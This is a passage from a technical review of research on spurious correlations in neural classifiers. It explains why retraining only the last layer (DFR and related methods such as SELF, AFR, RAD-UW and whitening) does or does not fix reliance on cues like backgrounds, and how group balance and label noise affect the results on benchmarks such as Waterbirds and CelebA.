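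Even when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes recovered little more than linear ones. In networks that didn't use the hard feature, a new last layer would have had no good core feature to reweight.

Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that networks learn good core features in many practical problems. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data, as Hermann and Lampinen's 256 examples may have been too few. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) also used functions of binary inputs but gave the network a continuous supply of new examples. The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue matched the label 99% of the time. Simpler cues and stronger correlations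 slowed this learning, and when the dataset was limited, slower learning led to worse final accuracy.

Theory supports the idea that the two features compete. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed a two-layer network whose inputs contain a core component and a spurious one. In their main example, the core component disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while the spurious one disagrees 10% of the time in one set of training data and 20% in another. They proved that standard training strengthens both features, but strengthens the spurious one more at every step. The proof covers a network without nonlinearities, and they treat the nonlinear case separately.

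*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly derives that, early in training, the network learns the cue faster if the cue is common and strong enough relative to the core feature.

If training learns the core feature slowly, the learned features may contain little of it for later steps to use. Chen and colleagues also analysed IRMv1, a training objective meant to make a model rely only on features whose relation to the label stays the same across different sets of data. In their analysis, IRMv1 does not learn new features, so its success depends on which features standard training learned first. Retraining only the last layer has the same limit.

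Chen and colleagues propose FeAT, a method that trains the features themselves. It repeatedly divides the training examples into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then trains on the first group to preserve existing features and on the second to learn new ones. They found that features trained this way improved the results of several robust training objectives on coloured digits and six more realistic datasets. FeAT takes much more computation than fitting a last layer, but it can add features the model lacks, which a new last layer can't do.

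A network may also learn a core feature fully even though that feature accounts for little of the variation in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The networks got both right on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the layer before the output. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Common methods for fitting a new last layer favour features that vary a lot, so the retrained layer may underuse a hard core feature even when the network has learned it accurately.

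### When the core feature is noisier than the cue

In the Dominoes experiments above, the core feature determined the label exactly. Real labels are often less certain. Doctors can disagree about a diagnosis, for example, while a hospital's marker on an X-ray is unambiguous. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what this does to the features. (They are a different group from the Ye and colleagues who tested DFR on chest X-rays.)

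A simplified version of their model has one core feature c and one cue s. In the training data,

y = c + ε_core

s = y + ε_cue

The two ε terms are independent noise with variances η²_core and η²_cue. The label depends on the core feature, and the cue depends on the label. In later data the link between cue and label disappears, and s = ε_cue. The combination of features that minimizes the training error is

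h = αc + (1 − α)s, where α = η²_cue / (η²_core + η²_cue)

Suppose a network has room for only one feature and learns h, a combination of the core feature c and the spurious feature s. The noisier c is, the smaller its share of h. A new last layer can multiply h by any number, but this scales c and s by the same factor.

Let c have a variance of 1. If the core noise is 0.1 and the cue noise is 0.4, then α = 0.8. Once the correlation breaks, c contributes 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 to the variance of h, and the cue contributes 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.016. Almost 98% of h is useful signal, so retraining works well. If the noise levels are swapped, α = 0.2. Then c contributes 0.04 and the cue 0.064, so only about 38% of h is signal, and no choice of last layer can raise that share.

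Ye and colleagues proved a more general version for two-layer linear networks with several features, assuming unlimited data and very small training steps. If the core feature is less noisy than the cue, then after long enough training and a new last layer, the error is at most

1 + η²_core / η²_cue

times the lowest possible error. With the first set of noise levels, this limit is 1.25. If the core feature is noisier, the error is at least

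1 + k η²_core / (2η²_cue)

times the lowest possible, where k is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data and the learned weights. Retraining can then fall far short even with unlimited data.

They tested the prediction by flipping labels. At each noise level, they fitted one last layer on features from a network trained on the task and another on the original pretrained features, then scored both on correct labels. In their version of Dominoes, with photographs as the core feature and digits as the cue, training on the task raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the digits were noisier than the photographs, but lowered it by up to 12 points when the photographs were noisier.

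On Waterbirds, where the background has 5% noise, training on the task raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the core feature had no noise and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% noise there. Training became harmful at 6%, close to the point the theory predicts. On CelebA, training still helped when the core feature had more noise than the cue, although the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. The theory seems to predict the direction of the effect better than the point where training becomes harmful.

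Freeze then Train proposes a remedy of the same name, which prevents the labels from influencing some of the pretrained features. It uses principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the directions in which the features vary most, and freezes the result. It then trains the remaining features in the usual way and fits a new last layer on both sets. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for different shares of frozen features.

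| Core noise | None frozen (standard training) | 25% frozen | 50% frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

These scores can't be compared with those from the earlier benchmarks, because Ye and colleagues group the images by background only. Freezing features brings no benefit with clean labels, but it recovers about five points with 10% label noise, where freezing everything works as well as freezing half. The pretrained features were already very good for Waterbirds, so the method's average gain of 0.3 points on CelebA is probably a better guide to its benefit on other datasets.

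### Skin lesions and mixed features

The problem of mixed features also occurs in a more realistic setting, images of skin lesions. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do. They added patches to malignant images to create the missing group, then applied DFR with 240 validation images, 60 from each group.

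| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| All test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, which uses whichever group is worst at each point, it rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group. The retrained model missed far fewer cancers but misclassified nearly four times as many benign lesions without patches as cancer.

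It is also unclear how much of the change has to do with patches. Before retraining, the model recognized malignant lesions about equally well with and without them. The training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set has equal numbers. Fitting the last layer on equal numbers would make the model label more lesions malignant regardless of patches. Consistent with this, accuracy rose in both malignant groups and fell in both benign groups.

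Le and colleagues learned more about the cue by inspecting individual features, or neurons. DFR gave a weight of zero to 96% of the features on the skin images and to 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches or to the edges of images. Of the features with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't.

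A linear layer can't separate the lesion signal from the patch signal within such a feature, because any weight scales both. If another feature contained only the patch signal, the layer could cancel the patch by giving that feature a weight of the opposite sign. But the L1 penalty discourages extra nonzero weights, and the patch-only features that Le and colleagues identified were among those DFR had discarded.

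Cancellation may be impossible for a feature that responds to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one. In images with a patch, the feature may contain little information about the lesion, and subtracting the patch signal would not recover that information.

The evidence for these mixed features comes from activation maps, which show the parts of an image where a feature responds most. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. They give examples of mixed features but don't count them, so the maps can't show how much the patch still affects the model's predictions.

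### Measuring and reducing the mixture

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the effect of the cue on predictions by intervening on the image. Using Dominoes with photographs and digits, they replaced one half of each image with the same half of another and recorded how much the output changed. They then calculated the core feature's share of the total change:

core share = change from replacing the photograph / (change from replacing the photograph + change from replacing the digit)

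The average share was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after DFR. It was 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation. DFR therefore removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

Chew and Wang traced most of the problem to averaging. In a convolutional network, each feature starts as a grid of responses to different parts of the image, which the network then averages into one number. On the Dominoes images, the same grid often responded to the digit in one place and the photograph in another. Each position usually responded to only one of the two, so the signals stayed separate until the network averaged the grid.

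Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module calculates the weights for each image, and the researchers train it together with the last layer on balanced data. The core share rose to 95.2%, almost the level of the network trained without the correlation. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the last layer changes more parameters but reached only 85.7%.

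Accuracy improved less than one might expect from these shares. On images where the cue was misleading, the method was 1.2 to 4.0 points more accurate than DFR across all six datasets in the main comparison. It gave no real advantage on coloured digits, where the core feature and the cue occupy the same pixels.

Qiu and colleagues found much less mixing. In their networks, almost every neuron specialized in either the core feature or the cue, and last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the cue's neurons. They report that the two features were also separate in the last layer on image datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the grids that Chew and Wang examined, but separation can be partial. DFR reduced the digit's share of the effect from about 30% to 18%, which would be difficult if every feature contained the same mixture.

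### Using features from earlier layers

Networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore gave the new linear layer features from the whole network. They first fitted a layer on all the features, using balanced data and a penalty that favours using few of them. They then kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a new classifier on those, again on balanced data.

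| Dataset | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

The gain on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs. On the skin lesions, scores varied by about two points between runs, so the 2.4-point gain is weak evidence. Results on Waterbirds got worse, perhaps because its pretrained features were already good and the additional ones mostly made the fit harder.

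Most of the features that Hameed and colleagues selected came from the later layers. When they selected features using unbalanced data, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Access to more layers thus gives the new classifier more spurious cues as well as more core features, and the balance of the data affects which it uses.

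## The data used for retraining

A new last layer can only use what the frozen features contain, but the retraining set determines which features it relies on. DFR needs a retraining set with equal groups, so someone has to label the cue in every example. In 2023, two new methods came close to DFR on several benchmarks without using such labels to fit the layer. Later tests suggest that balance matters a great deal and that the new methods had improved it indirectly, although one experiment had found gains when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data.

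### The "free lunch"

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar trained the whole network on a random 95% of each training set and fitted a new last layer on the other 5%. In both stages they sampled each class equally often but did not balance the groups. For comparison, they trained a whole network on all the data, also with balanced classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

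| Dataset | Whole network, all the data | New last layer, fitted on the held-out 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| CelebA | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| CivilComments | 60.2 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 | 64.4 |

Retraining helped a lot on CivilComments, moderately on CelebA and not at all on the other two datasets. LaBonte and colleagues called the improvement a "free lunch" because it required no extra data, labels or tuning. They could not explain it, since exceptions to the cue were as rare in the held-out 5% of the data as in the other 95%.

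The retraining examples had to be new to the network. When the researchers fitted the new layer on the same data used to train the features, worst-group accuracy hardly changed and was 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments.

### Looking for exceptions without group labels

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which searches the held-out data for examples in which the cue is likely to indicate the wrong class. The most successful version compares the fully trained network with a copy saved early in training. It picks the examples on which their predictions differ most, requires class labels for only those examples, and continues training the existing last layer on them.

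The made-up bird network from the first section shows why this can work. Suppose the weights on bird and background are (1, 2) in the final network and (2, 1) in the early copy. Then only the early copy classifies a waterbird on land correctly, so the two disagree where the background is misleading. LaBonte and colleagues proved a version of this for linear last layers that share features. Their result holds whichever model relies more on the cue.

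SELF used between 20 and 500 labelled examples. In the same setup, SELF and DFR had worst-group accuracies of 93.0% and 92.4% on Waterbirds, 83.9% and 87.0% on CelebA, 79.1% and 81.8% on CivilComments, and 70.7% and 70.8% on MultiNLI.

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples but gives them different weights. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trained a network on 80% of the training set and refitted its last layer on the remaining 20%. (They are a different group from the Qiu and colleagues who wrote *Complexity Matters*.) The weight of example i is proportional to

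βᵧ exp(−γpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the first model's probability for the correct label, and γ sets how much more weight goes to examples with a low pᵢ. The factor βᵧ is one divided by the number of examples in the class, so that small classes count as much as large ones. With γ = 4.4, an image with pᵢ = 0.10 counts about 42 times as much as one with pᵢ = 0.95.

On Waterbirds, that value of γ brought the groups close to balance. Landbirds on land made up 73% of the data but received 23% of the total weight. The corresponding figures were 4% and 15% for landbirds on water, 1% and 31% for waterbirds on land, and 22% and 31% for waterbirds on water. However, a fifth of the Waterbirds training set has only about 11 photographs of waterbirds on land, so nearly a third of the total weight falls on those few images.

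AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. These scores are 1.3 to 6.3 points below those Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on a pneumonia task that combined X-rays from two sources, with the source as the spurious cue. AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

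### An explanation that failed

Hill and colleagues, a team that included LaBonte and Muthukumar, set out to explain the free lunch. Their first hypothesis combined two known effects.

The first effect is neural collapse. When a classifier trains for a long time, the features of the training images in each class often move close to the average for that class. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so the average for waterbirds reflects a lot of water, and a last layer built around these averages would rely on the background. The features of held-out images would not collapse like this, because the network never trained on those images.

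The second effect is that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, slowly approaches the maximum-margin solution when it fits a linear layer without a penalty on the weights. This solution is the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Only those examples affect the boundary, so a handful of exceptions could matter as much as thousands of ordinary images. If both effects were strong, an imbalanced held-out set might be enough to correct the bias.

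To test for neural collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread of features within each class with the spread between the class averages. The ratio approaches zero as the features collapse. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would have needed 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the ratio from a few random projections, which needed about two megabytes. The ratio fell during the first few passes through the data, then levelled off, and did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. The values for training and held-out data were fairly similar, within a factor of ten.

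This test may have missed some of the collapse. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 feature values per image, 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer of a ResNet-50 uses. So they seem to have measured the grids of responses before the network averages them, and the averaged features could be closer to collapse.

The evidence against the margin explanation is more direct. A group's smallest margin on held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly, with a correlation close to zero on CivilComments, below 0.3 on Waterbirds and at most 0.53 on any dataset. The new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of training steps.

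### Varying the balance directly

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining works when the groups are better balanced in the retraining set than in the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class separately for the two sets, using 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and kept the size of each set constant. For comparison, they trained a whole network on as much data as the two stages used together, so that retraining would not benefit from having more data.

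Retraining gave clear gains only when the retraining set had the higher ratio, and it tended to lower worst-group accuracy when that set had the lower ratio. A last layer fitted at a given ratio scored about the same as a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments.

The average correlation between the two procedures' worst-group accuracies was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. Any two rising curves will correlate strongly when only five ratios are compared, so the similar accuracy levels are better evidence than the correlations. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a different type of image network.

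The researchers also ran both procedures on the benchmarks in their ordinary proportions, without balancing classes or groups. Retraining had helped when the classes were balanced, but here it gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets.

In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the balance of the retraining set. Zhang is one of Hill's co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

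Contrary to the pattern, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1, where the groups are equal in size. Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Qiao and colleagues that the best mixture for MultiNLI has more examples from the majority groups than from the minority groups. Equal groups are a sensible default, but they don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy.

### How balancing classes balances groups

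Balancing the classes can also bring the groups closer to balance. In CivilComments, only 11% of comments are toxic, so both toxic groups are small. Sampling equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments makes both toxic groups a much larger share of the data, without requiring labels for which comments mention an identity.

The next table shows how much this helps on each dataset. The shares come from the group sizes in the validation sets. The accuracies are worst-group scores from LaBonte and colleagues, who fitted last layers on half of each validation set. All figures are percentages.

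| Dataset | Rarest group's share, no balancing | Its share with equal classes | Accuracy, no balancing | Accuracy, equal classes | Accuracy, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 4.7 | 20.9 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. On CelebA, it triples the share of blond men, but only to 3%, and accuracy improves a lot but remains 13 points below the result with balanced groups. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so balancing them changes nothing.

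LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes both when training the whole model and when retraining the last layer, yet retraining was 20 points better on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues attribute the gap to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling examples from the rare class more often, which can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy when every layer is training but has much less effect on a linear layer trained on frozen features. This explanation fits a result LaBonte and colleagues cite, in which class-balanced training that stopped early reached 78.9% on CivilComments, close to what they got by retraining the last layer.

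AFR uses the first model's errors to balance groups. With γ = 0 it only balances the classes, and higher values also shift weight towards examples that the model got wrong, many of which are exceptions to the cue. This is less effective on CelebA because blond women are also fairly hard for the model to classify and far outnumber blond men, so they receive much of the extra weight.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether another formula would do better by training a small network to choose weights that balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network couldn't balance CelebA either. When they set the weights using the true group labels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 86%, four percentage points higher than with AFR.

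Balance does not explain everything, however. Only about 2% of the examples that SELF selected from CelebA were blond men, but SELF scored ten points higher than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. On CivilComments, one version of SELF selected the first model's worst errors. The worst group made up 51% of the selected comments, but worst-group accuracy was only about 63%. The retrained layer classified fewer than 1% of the selected comments correctly, even though it had trained on them. Many of them may have had wrong labels or needed information that the features lacked. The quality of the selected examples evidently matters too, and it may also help that SELF adjusts the old last layer instead of training one from scratch.

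### How many exceptions are enough

The two-feature worked example from the section on how retraining works shows how accuracy depends on the retraining set. The new layer classifies a misleading example correctly when the core feature, measured in the direction of the correct label, exceeds 0.5ρ/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between cue and label in the retraining set. Only the retraining data change from row to row.

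| How often the cue agrees with the label | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue | Accuracy when the cue misleads | Accuracy when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.275 | 0.652 | 2.6% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.419 | 0.465 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.200 | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0 | 92% | 92% |

Retraining the last layer on data with the original 95% agreement between cue and label changes nothing. Raising the share of exceptions from 5% to 25% improves results by about 80 points, and raising it from 25% to 50% adds only nine more.

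The curve is similar on real data. LaBonte and colleagues started with a balanced CelebA set of 92 images per group, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 83.7% with 46, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with two or three. Standard training had scored 44.1%, but part of the improvement from 44.1% to 61.1% came from balancing the classes.

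LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total gain, averaged across the four datasets. The detailed figures in their paper average only 56%, and range from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, a quarter of the worst-group data was fewer than ten images per rare group, and with even fewer the new layer did worse than standard training. A few dozen exceptions per group seem to be enough for a large improvement on these image datasets, but retraining with only a handful can make the model worse.

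Researchers can balance a set by discarding examples from the large groups or by giving the small groups more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues consider discarding essential. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two approaches give the same model with unlimited data, and in its experiments on CelebA both reached about 86%. Discarding made the results vary more between runs, since each run kept a different random subset. Hill and colleagues, however, found that discarding worked consistently better on CelebA, so which approach works better probably depends on other details of the training.

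### When the group labels are wrong

Mistakes in labelling the cue can undo much of the balancing, because exceptions are rare. If the cue agrees with the class label in 950 of 1,000 examples and annotators misjudge the cue 5% of the time, they will mark about 47 of the 950 ordinary examples as exceptions and correctly mark about 47 of the 50 real ones. Half of the apparent exceptions are then ordinary examples. If the set is balanced using these labels, the cue still agrees with the class label about 75% of the time, which in the worked example lowers accuracy on misleading cases from 92% to 83%. If annotators misjudge the cue 20% of the time, real exceptions make up only about 9% of the set after balancing, and accuracy falls to about 39%.

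Stromberg and colleagues proved for a simplified model that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong cue labels grows. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information and balancing has no effect. The researchers also added random errors to the benchmarks' cue labels and balanced the groups by discarding examples. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy in percent.

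| Dataset | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD-UW, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| CivilComments | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |

On MultiNLI, when 10% of the labels were wrong, balancing gave no benefit over retraining without it, which scored 65.5%. The benefit shrank more gradually on CelebA. Results on Waterbirds barely changed because its validation set is already balanced within each class, so random errors don't favour either background. On CivilComments, most of the benefit comes from balancing the classes, which errors in the cue labels don't affect.

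The last column shows RAD-UW, a method that Stromberg and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. It first fits a linear layer to the imbalanced data with a very strong L1 penalty, so that the layer uses few features and relies mostly on the cue. It then treats the examples this layer misclassifies as exceptions and gives them extra weight when it fits the final layer. On both CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD-UW did better than balancing with the cue labels once 10% of those labels were wrong.

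### Knowing the cue

SELF, AFR and RAD-UW don't use group labels to fit the new layer, but their developers used a small set of correct group labels to choose settings, so someone still had to know what the cue was. This practice remains common, and Wang and colleagues also rely on group-labelled validation data for ProME.

Choosing settings takes far fewer group labels than fitting a layer. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues got almost the full benefit of AFR with five group-labelled examples, while DFR, which had to fit its last layer on those five, did worse than standard training. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once more labels were available. Class-balanced retraining needs no group labels even for choosing settings, but on CelebA and MultiNLI it left much of the model's reliance on spurious cues in place.

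Methods that search for exceptions also depend on a proxy for the cue, usually the first model's errors or its disagreement with another model. An example with the wrong class label can look like an exception too. Stromberg and colleagues cite work by Oh and colleagues in which a small amount of class-label noise made most two-stage methods perform much worse.

LaBonte and colleagues expect their methods to do poorly when the cue matches the label in every example, because there are then no exceptions to select or give more weight to. Someone would have to collect or create exceptions, as Le and colleagues did by adding coloured patches to images of malignant lesions.

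## How the new layer is fitted

DFR fits a new last layer for Waterbirds using about 500 images, each with 2,048 features. Because there are more features than images, many different last layers classify the whole retraining set correctly, and some rely on the background far more than others. The fitting procedure determines which of these layers the repaired model uses.

### The maximum-margin classifier

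Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. An example's margin is its label times its score, yᵢ w · g(xᵢ), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction, so a margin means something only relative to the size of the weights. The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

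minimize Σ wⱼ² subject to yᵢ w · g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Logistic regression has no such condition, but on separable data it approaches the same solution. Larger weights then always reduce the loss, so without a penalty they grow without limit. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. An example with a large margin m adds about e^(−m) to the loss, so one with a margin of 10 adds about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20.

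Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. They also cite an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression with a squared penalty approaches the same classifier.

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier very slowly. The distance to it typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving that distance can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. In practice, training ends well before the last layer reaches this limit, and Hill and colleagues found that margins do not explain the gains from retraining. The maximum-margin classifier is still worth studying because its bias towards certain features also appears when the layer is fitted with an ordinary penalty.

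### Why features with large variance get more weight

Holstege and colleagues show this bias by changing coordinates. They describe the features by uncorrelated directions, where direction k has variance λₖ (unrelated to the penalty strength λ in DFR). They then divide each direction by its standard deviation to get whitened coordinates, which all have variance 1.

Let vₖ be the weight on direction k in these coordinates. It measures how much that direction contributes to a typical score. The corresponding weight in the original coordinates is vₖ/√λₖ, so the sum of squared weights becomes

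Σ vₖ²/λₖ

A given contribution to the score therefore costs less along a direction with a larger variance.

In the first section's example, the background feature was five times as large as the bird feature, so their variances were 25 and 1. For an ordinary waterbird on water, both features point to the correct class, and v_background + v_bird must equal 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gets 25/26 of that total from the background and 1/26 from the bird (about 0.96 and 0.04). If both variances were 1, it would get half from each.

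With a fixed squared penalty, the same sum appears in the logistic regression objective, so the bias doesn't depend on reaching the maximum-margin limit.

This argument applies to any feature with a large variance. To conclude that spurious cues are favoured, Holstege and colleagues also have to assume that these cues tend to lie along high-variance directions, a premise they take from earlier research. This is plausible for backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, but may not hold for every cue.

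### Memorizing the exceptions

If the layer had only those two directions, a single exception would correct it. Fitting a waterbird on land requires v_bird − v_background to be at least 1. Together with the first condition, this makes v_background zero in the solution with the smallest weights. But a layer with thousands of features can also fit an exception by using details found only in that image.

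Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues call this memorization in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They proved for a simplified model that if the layer relies on the cue, the squared size of the weights it needs grows with the number of exceptions. If it relies on a noisy core feature, it has to memorize some examples in every group, so the squared size grows with the number of examples in the whole dataset. Relying on the cue therefore takes smaller weights when exceptions are rare.

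The simulation by Holstege and colleagues uses a similar model with 1,000 training examples. The core feature is close to +1 or −1 and nearly always reveals the label. The cue is close to +5 or −5 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each example also has many noise features, with a combined length of about 20.

A rough calculation shows why the cue gets weight even though the core feature is almost perfect. A layer that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A layer that draws equally on both features needs weights of 0.5 and 0.1, whose squares are 0.25 and 0.01. The two features then cancel on each of the roughly 100 exceptions, so the noise features have to supply the missing margin of 1. This adds 1/20² = 0.0025 per exception, or 0.25 for all of them, which brings the sum to 0.51, about half that of the first layer. On a new exception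 the memorized details don't help, and the layer is close to guessing.

### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues propose fitting the layer in whitened coordinates, where every direction is penalized equally. Whitening requires no class or group labels. DFR already standardizes the features, which gives each one a variance of 1 but, unlike whitening, leaves them correlated. If 100 standardized features all carried the same background signal, their shared direction would still have a variance of 100.

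The objective of the whitened problem is proportional to the average squared margin on the training data, so scoring easy examples far above the required margin does not improve it. A layer that relies on the background tends to score ordinary images this way.

In the simulation, the researchers tested each layer on data in which the cue agreed with the label only half the time. When there were fewer noise features than examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, including on the worst group. When there were more, accuracy fell but was still far higher than without whitening.

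Their theorem covers the second case. As the numbers of examples and noise features grow in a fixed ratio, the weights on the core feature and the cue approach limits that don't depend on the number of noise features. Making the cue larger only shrinks its weight in proportion. With the simulation's settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the cue about 0.02.

The cue's contribution stays above zero and can be substantial when the features are noisier. If the noise variance in both features rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the same formulas give contributions of about 0.53 and 0.25. These limits are the ordinary least-squares weights for the two features. Whitening therefore removes the advantage the cue gets from its size, but not the one it gets from predicting the label in the training data.

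Holstege and colleagues fitted layers on the benchmarks with balanced classes but no group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitened features than with unprocessed ones, and 23.6 points higher than with standardized ones, so standardizing alone lowered accuracy by about ten points. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds gain may not carry over to the usual benchmark, because the validation set used here has only 13 images of waterbirds on land, which limits a balanced retraining set to 52 images instead of about 500. This version of DFR also used a squared penalty instead of L1. Whitening had similar effects on AFR. With NeuronTune, which removes features that are unusually active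 when the model makes mistakes, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

Whitening can fail when the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, is nearly singular. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample. Whitening stretches a direction with a variance of 0.0001 a hundredfold, and the layer can use the amplified noise to memorize examples. In the simulation, plain whitening did badly when there were about as many noise features as examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening, using a shrinkage estimator. This adjustment made no significant difference on the real benchmarks.

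Whitening can also reduce the core feature's share of the score. In the earlier example, if the bird direction had variance 25 and the background direction variance 1, the bird would supply 25/26 of the score, and whitening would reduce this to half. MultiNLI may be a mild case in which variance doesn't track spuriousness, since whitening made the layer use directions with less variance but hardly changed worst-group accuracy.

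### When weighting the examples stops working

Giving rare groups more weight, instead of discarding examples from the large groups, can lose its effect when the data are separable. The maximum-margin problem requires every example to have a margin of at least 1, however many times it is counted. Sagawa and colleagues point out that weighted and unweighted logistic regression therefore approach the same classifier.

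*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that importance weights can change how fast gradient descent converges, and that they affect the final solution on the part of the data that isn't separable. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) reports experiments with deep networks in which weighting had an effect early in training, but the effect faded once the network could separate the data. A squared penalty restored some of the effect.

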